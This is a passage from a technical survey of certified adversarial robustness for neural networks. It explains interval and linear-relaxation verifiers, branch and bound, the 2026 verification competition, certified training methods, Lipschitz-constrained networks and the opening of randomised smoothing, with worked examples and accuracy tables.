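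The proof translates a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "a or b or not c". One way to translate it is to give the network an input between 0 and 1 for each variable and a ReLU unit for each clause. For the clause above, the unit computes ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)). If every input is 0 or 1, the result is 1 when the clause fails and 0 when it holds. Two more units for each variable compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero only if x is 0 or 1. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes all these quantities zero, so an exact verifier has to solve the puzzle.

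*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 test networks of this kind, with up to 100 variables and a single hidden layer. Half come from puzzles with a solution and half from puzzles without one. Since the organisers know the right answers, they can use these networks to detect faulty verifiers.

Approximate verification is also hard. Li and colleagues cite a proof that, unless every NP problem has a fast solution, no fast verifier can always certify even a fixed fraction of the true distance. These results concern the worst case, however, and a particular network may be easy to verify, especially if few of its units can switch state within the budget.

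### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the cheapest verifier. It calculates a range for every unit, one layer at a time:

1. Give each input value the range from x − ε to x + ε.
2. For each weighted sum in the next layer, calculate the midpoint of its range from the midpoints of the incoming ranges. Its half-width is the sum of the incoming half-widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight.
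3. Apply ReLU to both ends of the range.
4. Repeat up to the last layer, and take the lower end of the range for each mⱼ.

For a network with no hidden layer, the output interval from interval bound propagation (IBP) has half-width ε‖w‖₁. This equals the worst change in a linear score, so the bound is exact. Hidden layers make the bound looser because IBP keeps a separate range for each unit and ignores how the units' values depend on each other.

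Suppose x lies between −0.1 and 0.1 and the margin is

ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x + 0.9)

Both units are always on, so the margin is (x + 1) − (x + 0.9), which is 0.1 for every x. IBP gives the first unit a range of 0.9 to 1.1 and the second a range of 0.8 to 1.0. Subtracting the second unit's largest value from the first unit's smallest gives a lower bound of −0.1, so IBP can't certify the prediction, even though the prediction never changes. The margin would reach −0.1 only if x were −0.1 in the first unit and 0.1 in the second at the same time.

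### Linear relaxation

CROWN, a method from 2018, avoids this error by bounding each unit with linear functions of the input instead of fixed numbers. In the example, it keeps x + 1 and x + 0.9 as they are, so the two x terms cancel and the bound is exactly 0.1.

Units that can switch state need an approximation. Suppose the input z to a ReLU ranges from l, which is negative, to u, which is positive. CROWN encloses the unit's graph between two straight lines:

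αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. The lower line passes through the origin and stays on or below the graph for any slope α from 0 to 1.

CROWN then works backwards from the margin. It replaces each unit's output with the lower line if the output's weight is positive, and with the upper line if the weight is negative. It repeats this for each earlier layer until only the input remains, which leaves a linear lower bound on the margin, a·x′ + b, that holds for any permitted input x′. The smallest value of this bound within an L∞ budget of ε around the original input x is a·x + b − ε‖a‖₁.

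The choice of α can decide whether the proof succeeds. Take the margin ReLU(x) − 0.25x + 0.02, again with x between −0.1 and 0.1. Its true minimum is 0.02, at x = 0. With α = 0 the lower bound is −0.005, and with α = 1 it is −0.055, so neither proves the margin positive. With α = 0.25 the x terms cancel and the bound is exactly 0.02. A refinement called α-CROWN looks for good slopes by gradient ascent. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time without making the verifier unsound.

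Better bounds take more computation. According to Li and colleagues, in a network with w units per layer, the computation for each layer grows with w² for interval bounds and w³ for linear bounds.

### The convex relaxation barrier

Tuning the slopes is not always enough. Suppose x₁ and x₂ both lie between −0.1 and 0.1, and the margin is

0.25 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The two ReLU outputs never add up to more than 0.2, so the true minimum is 0.05. Each output can reach 0.2 on its own, so IBP gives a lower bound of −0.15. Linear relaxation replaces each ReLU with its upper line, 0.5z + 0.1, which gives the bound 0.05 − x₁, whose minimum is −0.05. Changing the slope α of the lower lines can't improve this, because the bound doesn't use them. The upper line can't be improved either, since it is the tightest convex bound on a single unit. When x₁ is 0.1 and x₂ is 0, the relaxation allows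 both units to output 0.15, although their true output is 0.1.

Salman and colleagues named this limit the convex relaxation barrier in 2019. They found that even the best relaxation that treats each unit separately often leaves a wide gap between what a verifier can prove and what attacks can break. A verifier can get past the barrier by bounding several units together. In the example, joint bounds would capture that x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ can't both be 0.2. The computation for joint bounds can grow exponentially with the size of the network if they cover enough units.

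### Branch and bound

The usual way past the barrier is to split the problem into cases. Branch and bound picks a unit that can be on or off and considers the inputs that turn it on separately from those that turn it off. The unit is linear in each case, so it needs no approximation.

In the last example, the verifier might first split on the sign of x₁ + x₂. If this sum is negative, the first ReLU outputs zero and the other at most 0.2, so the margin is at least 0.05 and this case is proved. If the sum is positive or zero, the bound is still −0.05, so the verifier splits that case on the sign of x₁ − x₂. The margin is then 0.25 − 2x₁ if x₁ − x₂ is positive and 0.25 − x₁ − x₂ otherwise. Neither can fall below 0.05, which completes the proof.

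The verifier needed three final cases out of a possible four. The saving has to be far greater on a large network, because thirty units that can switch state give about a billion combinations. Verification is then feasible only if the bounds settle most branches early. The search ends when every case has a positive bound, the verifier finds an adversarial example, or time runs out.

### The 2026 verification competition

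VNN-COMP is an annual contest in which the organisers run every verifier on hardware of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. Eleven teams submitted tools in 2026, up from eight the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The main track grew from 16 sets of problems to 24 over the same period.

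α,β-CROWN won in 2026. It combines CROWN bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors, and it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 problems settled. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, gives an idea of how much the refinements contribute. It runs PGD and then tries CROWN bounds with optimised slopes, but never splits a problem into cases. It found 1,007 counterexamples, nearly as many as the winner, but proved only 544 properties. The comparison somewhat favours the winner, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and some problem sets leave out properties that plain CROWN can prove.

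The problem sets cover a wide range of network sizes.

| Problem set | Parameters | Input values that vary |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | up to 150,528 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The largest lattice network has 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and some of the 18 VGG-16 problems change a single pixel. The table also includes networks whether or not any tool solved their problems. The vision transformers are tiny by current standards, because the team that proposed them removed layers to make verification feasible. They classify only about 60% of unattacked pictures correctly, and the budget is 1/255. The 94% is therefore a score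 on problems chosen for a contest, and gives little indication of the share of pictures that a verifier could certify on a modern classifier.

The contest also tests soundness. One set of problems contains counterexamples that its designers made hard to find with PGD, to catch verifiers that certify false properties. SobolBox, another entry, accepts a property as proved if the range of outputs it has found by sampling and optimisation contains no violation, and its developer acknowledges that this is unsound. Rounding errors can also make a verifier unsound, even if its method is correct. Ladner and colleagues recorded one incorrect result for α,β-CROWN and none for Vibecheck.

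### Training on the bound

Certified training puts the verifier's bound into the loss. IBP training replaces each margin mⱼ with its interval lower bound and calculates the cross-entropy from these bounds, which gives a loss at least as high as the true worst case. With two classes and a lower bound m̲, the loss is log(1 + e^(−m̲)).

In the example where the margin is always 0.1, the interval bound is −0.1, so the IBP loss is 0.74, compared with a true loss of 0.64. Training can close this gap without changing any prediction. A network that outputs 0.1 without adding x and subtracting it again computes the same function and has an IBP loss of 0.64. IBP training therefore favours networks on which intervals are accurate, even though intervals are very loose on ordinary networks.

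This helps to explain why loose bounds can train better networks than tight ones. Mao and colleagues also point to earlier findings that tighter relaxations make the loss surface discontinuous and more sensitive to changes in the weights. In CROWN, for example, a common rule sets the slope α to 1 if a unit's range extends further above zero than below it, and to 0 otherwise. If the margin is ReLU(x) − 0.25x + 0.02 and x ranges from −0.1 to 0.1, a tiny shift in that range can switch α from 0 to 1 and make the bound jump from −0.005 to −0.055. Interval bounds don't have these jumps, which make gradient descent work poorly.

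Tighter bounds sometimes train better networks than looser ones. In the results of Mao and colleagues, CROWN-IBP, which uses intervals for the hidden layers and linear bounds for the final scores, beats IBP at 2/255, with 57.11% certified accuracy to 55.99%, but loses at 8/255, with 32.59% to 35.28%. The 2/255 result is an exception to the claim by Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, that tighter relaxations consistently train worse networks.

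IBP training greatly reduces accuracy on unattacked pictures. The seven-layer network in *CTBENCH* classifies 91.27% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly after ordinary training, but only 67.49% after IBP training at 2/255 and 48.51% at 8/255. Each layer multiplies the half-widths of the intervals by the absolute values of its weights, and the error in the intervals grows exponentially with depth. To keep the final range narrow, training must suppress much of what the network could otherwise compute. Mao and colleagues found that certified networks have fewer active units.

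### Between the attack and the interval

Adversarial training underestimates the worst-case loss and IBP training overestimates it, so later methods aim for a value in between. They do it in different ways:

- SABR runs PGD to find a harmful input, draws a small box around it inside the permitted region, and applies IBP to that box alone. If the small box is a tenth as wide as the full one, the intervals start a tenth as wide.
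- TAPS splits the network in two. IBP gives a box of possible values at the point where the parts meet, and PGD then searches that box for values that raise the final loss. The overestimate from IBP and the underestimate from PGD partly cancel.
- STAPS applies TAPS to the small box that SABR uses.
- MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the two losses, (1 − α) × PGD loss + α × IBP loss, where α is now the weight on IBP.

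These training losses are no longer guaranteed to be upper bounds on the worst-case loss. The certificates are still valid, because a sound verifier checks the finished network separately. But verification takes more computation and generally needs branch and bound, because plain interval bounds are too loose on networks trained this way.

De Palma calls such losses expressive if a single setting moves them continuously from the PGD loss to the IBP loss. Melis and colleagues tested the effect of this setting on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, by lowering the weight on IBP in their own mixed loss from 0.05 to 0.0005. Accuracy rose both without an attack and under AutoAttack. Certified accuracy also rose at first but then fell sharply, as the networks became too hard to verify.

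### What interval methods can express

Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved in 2020 that a ReLU network can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, with interval bounds that are also as accurate as desired. Interval bounds can therefore be accurate on more than very simple functions, and IBP needs this to be useful, however much a network is trained. The proof does not guarantee that the network is small or that training would find it.

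Interval bounds are not always exact. For example, a network can compute the absolute value of x as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). When x is between −0.1 and 0.1, the true output is between 0 and 0.1, but interval bounds give a range of 0 to 0.2. Later work by the same three researchers showed that no ReLU network for this function makes interval bounds exact on every input range. They also proved that for any network that classifies just three points, there is some true robustness property that intervals cannot prove.

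Tighter relaxations remove some of these limits. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader and colleagues (2024) proved that these relaxations can be exact for a wider class of functions of one input. But with two inputs, even the tightest relaxation that treats units separately cannot be exact for any ReLU network that computes the larger of two numbers. These theorems don't limit certified accuracy, because a classifier needs only a positive bound on its margin, not an exact one. They do suggest that certified training restricts what a network can learn, as does the loss of ordinary accuracy.

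### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

The newest methods try to recover some of that accuracy by distilling from a robust teacher, an adversarially trained network that is accurate and hard to fool but nearly impossible to certify. The student has the same architecture and trains with an IBP term so that a verifier can check it. In CC-Dist, by De Palma, the student also learns to match the teacher's features just before the final layer. In AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, the student is given an attacked image and learns to reproduce the class probabilities that the teacher gives for the original.

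The table compares these with earlier methods. The first six rows come from Mao and colleagues, who tuned every method on the same seven-layer network.

| Training (CIFAR-10, L∞) | Unattacked, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Unattacked, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60% | 57.11% | 48.25% | 32.59% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 52.71% | 35.34% |
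| TAPS | 74.44% | 61.27% | 49.96% | 35.25% |
| STAPS | 77.05% | 64.21% | 51.49% | 35.11% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 35.41% |
| CC-Dist | 81.59% | 64.43% | 55.18% | 35.05% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| MTL-IBP, trained by Ladner and colleagues | 83.54% | 66.04% | 57.19% | 35.49% |
| SortNet | 67.72% | 56.94% | 54.84% | 40.39% |

At 2/255, certified accuracy has risen by about ten points since IBP. At 8/255, ReLU networks have gained only about half a point, and the progress has been in accuracy on unattacked inputs. SortNet does much better at 8/255, but it is a different kind of network, designed to limit how fast its scores can change. De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at 8/255.

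It is unclear how much distillation contributes. De Palma trained each network six times and found that CC-Dist raised certified accuracy at 2/255 from 63.51% to 64.43%, a difference larger than the variation between runs. At 8/255, the difference was within that variation. Melis and colleagues report that AD-CERT beats CC-Dist by 5.40 points at 2/255 in a controlled comparison, but their version of CC-Dist reached only 59.80%, well below De Palma's own result. AD-CERT leads that result by 0.65 points, and the two papers used different verifiers. The newer MTL-IBP networks, which the competition report includes as a source of difficult problems, have higher certified accuracy at 2/255 than either distillation method and did not need a teacher. Careful tuning seems to matter at least as much as distillation. Mao and colleagues had already tuned plain IBP to raise its certified accuracy at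 2/255 from a published 52.85% to 55.99%.

The best empirical robust accuracy at 8/255 is 73.71%, for the network of Bartoldson and colleagues, about twice the highest certified accuracy of any ReLU network in the table. That network's accuracy at 2/255 should be at least as high, since the 8/255 budget includes every change of up to 2/255. Most of the gap at 8/255 comes from the far larger scale of that network's training. On the seven-layer network, the best adversarial training in *CTBENCH* gives 42.48% accuracy under attack, seven points above the certified accuracy of MTL-IBP. It also gives 78.95% accuracy on unattacked pictures, compared with 54.28% for MTL-IBP, so at this size training for a certificate reduces ordinary accuracy much more than robustness.

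Larger networks might narrow the gap, but they are harder to verify. Ladner and colleagues also trained a wider version of the seven-layer network at 2/255. Its certified accuracy was 60.28%, compared with 66.04% for the narrower one, but α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 14.33% of the pictures for the wider network and 6.58% for the narrower one. If both networks were robust on all their undecided pictures, the wider one would reach 74.61% and the narrower one 72.62%, so the wider network may be more robust.

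## Lipschitz networks: certificates from a known maximum slope

A verifier has to analyse the network again for every picture, and on larger networks it often runs out of time. A Lipschitz network avoids this because its design sets a known limit on how fast its scores can change as the input changes. Proving a prediction robust then takes one run of the network, a subtraction and a division.

### The certificate

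Write F(x) for the list of class scores that a network gives to an input x. Its Lipschitz constant L is the smallest number for which

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖₂ ≤ L‖x − x′‖₂ for every pair of inputs x and x′

A perturbation of length ε therefore moves the list of scores by at most Lε. The margin falls fastest when this movement lowers the correct class's score and raises a rival's by the same amount. Each score then changes by Lε/√2, so the margin falls by √2·Lε. The prediction cannot change while that is less than the margin, which gives a certified radius of

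radius = margin / (√2·L)

If L is 1 and the two highest scores are 0.9 and 0.4, the margin is 0.5 and the radius is 0.354. Multiplying every score by 100, as defensive distillation in effect did, multiplies both the margin and L by 100, so the radius stays the same. An upper bound on L also gives a valid certificate, but the radius is smaller. If we use the L∞ norm for both the inputs and the scores, the radius is the margin divided by 2L instead of √2L.

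The target for most of these networks is an L2 radius of 36/255, or 0.141, which is less than a third of the usual L2 budget of 0.5. An attacker could reach this limit by changing one colour value by 36 brightness steps, or 1,296 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture by one step each. When L is 1, certifying a picture at this radius requires a margin of 0.2.

A gradient penalty gives no certificate, because the slope can rise just beyond the training picture. If the margin is 0.5 at the picture and falls with a slope of 1 up to a distance of 0.01 and a slope of 50 after that, the boundary is only about 0.02 away, not the 0.5 that the slope at the picture implies. A Lipschitz constant rules this out because it limits the slope between every pair of inputs, including pictures the network has never seen.

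### Why ordinary networks get useless certificates

Every network built from standard layers other than attention has a finite Lipschitz constant, but calculating it exactly is NP-hard. Multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper bound that is easier to compute. A linear layer's constant is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which its weight matrix stretches any vector, and ReLU's constant is 1. If 20 layers each have a spectral norm of 2, the product is about a million, and a margin of 10 gives a certified radius of about 0.000007.

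The true constant may be far smaller than the product of the layers' constants. Suppose one layer doubles its first input and halves its second, and the next layer halves the first and doubles the second. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave the input unchanged and have a constant of 1. The product is exact only if the direction each layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most.

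Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem because they rotate or reflect vectors without changing their lengths. Their stretch factor is exactly 1 in every direction, so multiplying the factors across layers doesn't loosen the bound. Most Lipschitz networks therefore use orthogonal or nearly orthogonal weights and have an overall constant of at most 1.

Even with a better estimate of L, an ordinary network would have only a small certified radius. On one picture, the margin of the ResNet-56 that Brau and colleagues plotted falls from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so no valid certificate for that picture can exceed that distance. For the same picture, a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24, although its margin is only about 0.34.

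*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) proves that using one constant for all inputs need not limit which pictures can be certified, even though a proof only needs the slope near each picture. If local slopes certify a finite set of pictures at radius ε, pictures of different classes must be more than 2ε apart. A score equal to the distance to a boundary halfway between the classes then has a slope of 1 everywhere and certifies the same pictures. The proof does not guarantee that training will find such a classifier.

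### A penalty towards orthogonal weights

Designers can limit a network's maximum slope through the training loss, the layers or the optimiser. Randomised smoothing also limits the slope, but by adding noise without changing the network's weights.

Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, used the loss. Their penalty on each weight matrix W is

(β/2)‖WᵀW − I‖²

where I is the identity matrix. It is zero when the columns of W have length 1 and are at right angles. Minimising it fully after every training step would take too long, so they take a single step:

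W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW

This changes each of the matrix's stretch factors s, known as singular values, to (1 + β)s − βs³. With β = 0.5, a factor of 0.8 becomes 0.944 after one step and 0.995 after two.

Residual networks need another change, because each block adds its input to the output of its transformation. Even if that transformation has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the sum can have a constant of 2, so the whole network's constant can double with each block. Parseval networks take a weighted average of the two instead, which keeps the constant from exceeding 1.

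Cisse and colleagues report that their networks resist attack better than ordinary ones. But training balances the orthogonality penalty against the classification loss, so the weights end up only close to orthogonal. If 20 layers each have a spectral norm of 1.02, the bound on the network's Lipschitz constant is 1.49, and a certificate calculated with a constant of 1 would overstate the radius by almost half.

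### Layers that satisfy the limit by construction

A formula can guarantee the limit exactly by converting a matrix θ, which training adjusts freely, into an operation with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The table gives the formulas for fully connected layers, where A = θ − θᵀ and D is a diagonal matrix of the row sums of the absolute values of θᵀθ.

| Layer | Output for input x, leaving out any bias added afterwards | Effect on lengths |
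|---|---|---|
| Cayley | (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹x | Preserves them |
| SOC | (I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …)x | Preserves them, apart from truncation error |
| AOL | θD^(−1/2)x | Never increases them |
| SLL | x − 2θD⁻¹ReLU(θᵀx + b) | Never increases distances between inputs |
| BRO | (I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ)x | Preserves them |

Cayley and SOC both turn A into a rotation. In two dimensions, A has zeros on its diagonal and a and −a elsewhere, and the full SOC series rotates the input by a radians. BRO reflects the input. AOL rescales each column of θ according to its length and its overlap with the other columns, which requires no matrix inversion. If the columns are already at right angles to each other, each gets length 1. In practice, training tends to make AOL and SLL layers nearly orthogonal.

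These formulas take more computation for convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights across the whole picture. Cayley and BRO use a Fourier transform to turn the convolution into a separate small matrix for each frequency, then transform the result back. They have to do this at every layer, even when the trained network classifies a picture. SOC also recalculates its series for each picture, while AOL can calculate its weights once and store them.

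The guarantee also depends on the code implementing the formula correctly. In *Orthogonium*, Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) describe a software library of such layers and report that the library's tests uncovered critical errors in existing implementations.

### Optimising on orthogonal matrices

With the formulas in the table, training has to calculate the conversion from θ and differentiate through it at every step. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, avoid this by starting with orthogonal matrices and changing the optimiser so that they stay orthogonal. In outline, each update has three steps:

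1. Calculate the ordinary gradient and remove the part that would take the matrix away from orthogonality.
2. Turn what remains into a small rotation, using the same series as SOC.
3. Multiply the current matrix by that rotation.

The series needs only a few terms because each rotation is small. Its first three terms, I + A + A²/2, stretch vectors by about 12% for a rotation of 1 radian, but by only one part in ten million for 0.03 radians. SOC needs more terms because it uses the series to represent a layer's whole transformation. LipNeXt replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the training data to stop small errors from accumulating.

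No known method of this kind works directly on convolutional weights, so LipNeXt uses no convolutions. At each position in the picture, the network holds a list of numbers, called channels. LipNeXt shifts some channels one position up, down, left or right, so that neighbouring positions exchange information. A shift only reorders numbers, so it preserves lengths. Hu and colleagues prove that, if the picture wraps around at its edges, shifts (with or without a change of sign) are the only single-channel convolutions that preserve all distances.

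Shifting a quarter of the channels worked best. With that setting, a CIFAR-10 network classified 85.0% of unattacked pictures correctly, compared with 62.2% when it shifted none and 79.0% when it shifted all of them. Hu and colleagues suggest that shifting every channel discards information about where things were in the picture.

### Training for large margins

A network with a limited slope can still give certificates too small to be useful, because its margins may be tiny. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) trained one architecture with a Lipschitz constant of 1 under two settings of the same loss. One setting gave 93.2% accuracy on unattacked CIFAR-10 pictures and 0.0% certified accuracy at 36/255. The other, which rewards larger margins, gave 76.8% and 61.7%.

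The hinge loss directly measures how far the margin falls short of √2·Lε, and is zero if the margin is large enough. With ε = 36/255 and L = 1, a margin of 0.05 gives a loss of 0.15, and any margin above 0.2 gives zero loss. A smoother alternative subtracts a fixed amount from the correct class's score before calculating the cross-entropy, so the loss is low only if that score exceeds the others by more than the fixed amount.

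GloRo, the method of Leino and colleagues, adds an "abstain" class instead. In its simplest form for a single constant L, the score of this class is

highest score among the other classes + √2·Lε

where "other" means every class except the predicted one. The predicted class beats "abstain" exactly when its margin exceeds √2·Lε, that is, when the certificate covers radius ε. With L = 1 and top scores of 0.9 and 0.4, the abstain score is 0.6 at a radius of 36/255, so the prediction stands. At 108/255 it is 1.0, and the network abstains.

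Training then uses the ordinary cross-entropy loss and treats "abstain" as always wrong. Because L is part of the abstain score, training can lower this loss by reducing L as well as by increasing the margins. GloRo can therefore use ordinary layers, whose spectral norms it estimates during training and multiplies to get L. It certified 63% of MNIST pictures at an L2 radius of 1.58, several points more than any earlier method, although researchers later found exploitable flaws in the published certifier.

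Later losses vary the emphasis from picture to picture. EMMA, which LipNeXt uses, sets the required margin for each picture according to which wrong class is closest. The logit-annealing loss that Lai and colleagues introduced with BRO reduces the reward for enlarging margins that are already large, so training concentrates on pictures that are not yet certified.

### Certified accuracy of LipNeXt and earlier networks

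The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, first after training on the dataset's own images alone and then after adding training images generated by a diffusion model. Hu and colleagues took the figures for the other methods from earlier papers.

| Network | Unattacked | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 108/255 | Unattacked, generated data | 36/255, generated data | 108/255, generated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
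| Cayley | 74.6% | 61.4% | 32.1% | 86.7% | 77.7% | 54.3% |
| SOC | 76.3% | 62.6% | 36.0% | 86.6% | 78.2% | 54.1% |
| AOL | 71.6% | 64.0% | 49.0% | – | – | – |
| SLL | 73.3% | 64.8% | 47.1% | 85.6% | 76.8% | 53.3% |
| BRO | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% | 87.2% | 78.3% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% | 88.2% | 79.2% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt, 512 million parameters | – | – | – | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |

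The choice of layer seems to matter less than the data. With generated data, Cayley, SOC, SLL and BRO are within 1.5 points of each other at both radii. They differ much more in the left half of the table, but the networks in that half also differ in size and design. For the same LipNeXt network, generated data adds 6.0 points at 36/255 and 11.6 at 108/255.

Doubling LipNeXt's size raises accuracy by 4.5 points on unattacked pictures and 2.5 points at 36/255, but by only 0.9 at 108/255. Without generated data, AOL still has the highest certified accuracy at 108/255, but its accuracy on unattacked pictures is much lower.

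Certified accuracy remains well below the best empirical results. The leading network on RobustBench keeps 84.97% accuracy under attack at an L2 budget of 0.5, while the larger LipNeXt has a certified accuracy of 55.8% at a slightly smaller budget of 108/255 (about 0.42). LipNeXt's accuracy under attack might be higher than 55.8%, so these figures do not measure how much less robust it is.

The LipNeXt network for ImageNet has two billion parameters, far more than earlier Lipschitz networks. Its certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 is 41.2%, and its accuracy on unattacked pictures is 57.0%. A second network, which Hu and colleagues trained for a radius of 1, has 22.4% certified accuracy and 41.0% accuracy on unattacked pictures. A radius of 1 is still small for a picture with 150,528 values, since changing half of them by one brightness step each would exceed it.

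At a radius of 1, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is about eight points above the 14.2% of the previous best Lipschitz network. At 36/255, it beats a BRO network of 86 million parameters by 3.6 points, but by only 0.5 points if that network trains with generated data, which LipNeXt did not use on ImageNet. LipNeXt's certified accuracy rises slowly with its size. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, making the layers four times as wide took about sixteen times as many parameters and raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%.

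### What these networks can express

Limiting every layer to a Lipschitz constant of 1 could exclude functions that the network needs to compute. For example, |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1, since its slope is always 1 or −1, and an ordinary ReLU network computes it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Mapping x to the pair (x, −x) stretches lengths by √2, so the limit requires dividing the pair by √2. Adding the two outputs can also stretch lengths by √2 and requires the same division, so the network computes only |x|/2. A certificate from this score would be half as large as it should be.

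GroupSort solves this problem. It is an activation function that sorts small groups of values instead of setting negative ones to zero. It turns the pair (x/√2, −x/√2) into (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2). The next layer subtracts the second value from the first and divides by √2, which gives exactly |x|. Anil and colleagues proved in 2019 that GroupSort networks can approximate any function with a Lipschitz constant of 1. Brau and colleagues caution that the proof applies to limits measured in L∞ and does not carry over easily to L2.

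ReLU is sufficient for residual networks. With a single input, θ = 1 and no bias, an SLL layer computes x − 2ReLU(x), which equals −|x|. Murari and colleagues proved in 2025 that residual ReLU networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can approximate any function with that constant on a bounded region. Both results cover functions with a single output, whereas a classifier outputs one score per class.

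Experiments also suggest that expressiveness does not limit certified accuracy. Prach and Lampert trained a Lipschitz network without random changes to the pictures and certified nearly all of the CIFAR-10 training set, even at an L2 radius of 1, but the network's certified accuracy was much worse on test pictures.

### The return on more data

Prach and Lampert trained Lipschitz networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, with more passes over the smaller subsets to keep total computation the same. Each doubling of the data raised certified accuracy at 36/255 by about five points. At that rate, a gain of 20 points takes about sixteen times as much data. Extra computation on the same data helped much less.

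The growth can't continue indefinitely, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, and on MNIST the curve was already flattening. Generated pictures extended the trend beyond the 50,000 in the CIFAR-10 training set, but the gains eventually shrank when the network stayed the same size, perhaps partly because generated pictures are of lower quality. Generated pictures can also bring in information from outside the training set. One earlier network, with 78.1% certified accuracy, used a million generated pictures filtered by a model trained on 940 million images.

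A theorem in the same paper suggests why robustness needs so much data. Suppose each input has many coordinates equal to 1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule assigns a class to each combination. One extra coordinate also indicates the class, but its value is tiny. An ordinary classifier can use this coordinate, but an attacker can erase it, so a robust classifier has to learn the rule from the others. Because the rule is arbitrary, the training examples give no information about combinations they don't include, and 20 coordinates have about a million combinations.

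CIFAR-10 shares this property to some extent. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions along which the pictures vary most, leaving 2% of the variation. An ordinary network trained on what remained still classified 85% of test pictures correctly, but a Lipschitz network had a certified accuracy of only 9%, even on the training pictures. Real pictures don't follow an arbitrary rule, so the theorem does not show that they need an exponential amount of data.

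### Why standard attention has no finite constant

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, rely on attention, which replaces each item in a sequence with a weighted average of all the items. Attention computes the weights by applying softmax to products between items. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that this operation has no finite Lipschitz constant if the inputs can be arbitrarily large.

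If all the attention layer's own weights are 1 and its input is the sequence 0, R, −R, the output for the first item is the plain average, which is 0. Raising that item slightly above 0 makes the softmax give more weight to R and less to −R. As the item moves away from 0, the output initially changes with a slope of (2R² + 1)/3, which is 67 when R is 10 and 6,667 when R is 100. The slope has no upper limit because R can be arbitrarily large.

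Limiting the magnitude of the inputs makes attention's Lipschitz constant finite, but it can still be large. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) derives a bound that grows with the square root of the sequence length, and constructs inputs for two language models, BERT and GPT-2, on which the slope grows at that rate. On ordinary text, the slope grew more slowly, with the fourth root of the length. Kim and colleagues instead base the attention weights on the squared distance between items, which gives a finite constant for inputs of any magnitude, but their bound also grows with sequence length.

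Limiting the Lipschitz constant of a whole transformer greatly reduces its accuracy. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025), a language model with 145 million parameters and a constant below 10 had 21% accuracy on internet text. Matching an ordinary model's 39.4% required a bound of 10²⁶⁴, far too large for a useful certificate. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

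## Randomised smoothing: certificates from votes under noise

Randomised smoothing treats the network as a black box, unlike verifiers and Lipschitz layers, which depend on its internals. It runs the network on many noisy copies of an input, predicts the class that gets the most votes, and calculates a certified radius from the size of the majority.

The network that casts the votes is the base classifier, f. The noise η adds an independent random number to each input value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier is

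g(x) = the class c for which the probability that f(x + η) = c is highest

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g, not the base classifier f. Training f on noisy pictures certifies nothing by itself, because an attacker can still look for one of the rare nearby inputs that f gets wrong. One such input doesn't change g's answer, because g takes a vote over f's answers on many noisy copies of the picture. To change the result, the attacker has to move the picture far enough that wrong answers become common among those copies.

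The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. For an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values, noise with σ = 0.5 typically has an L2 length of about 194, while the certified radii are around 1.

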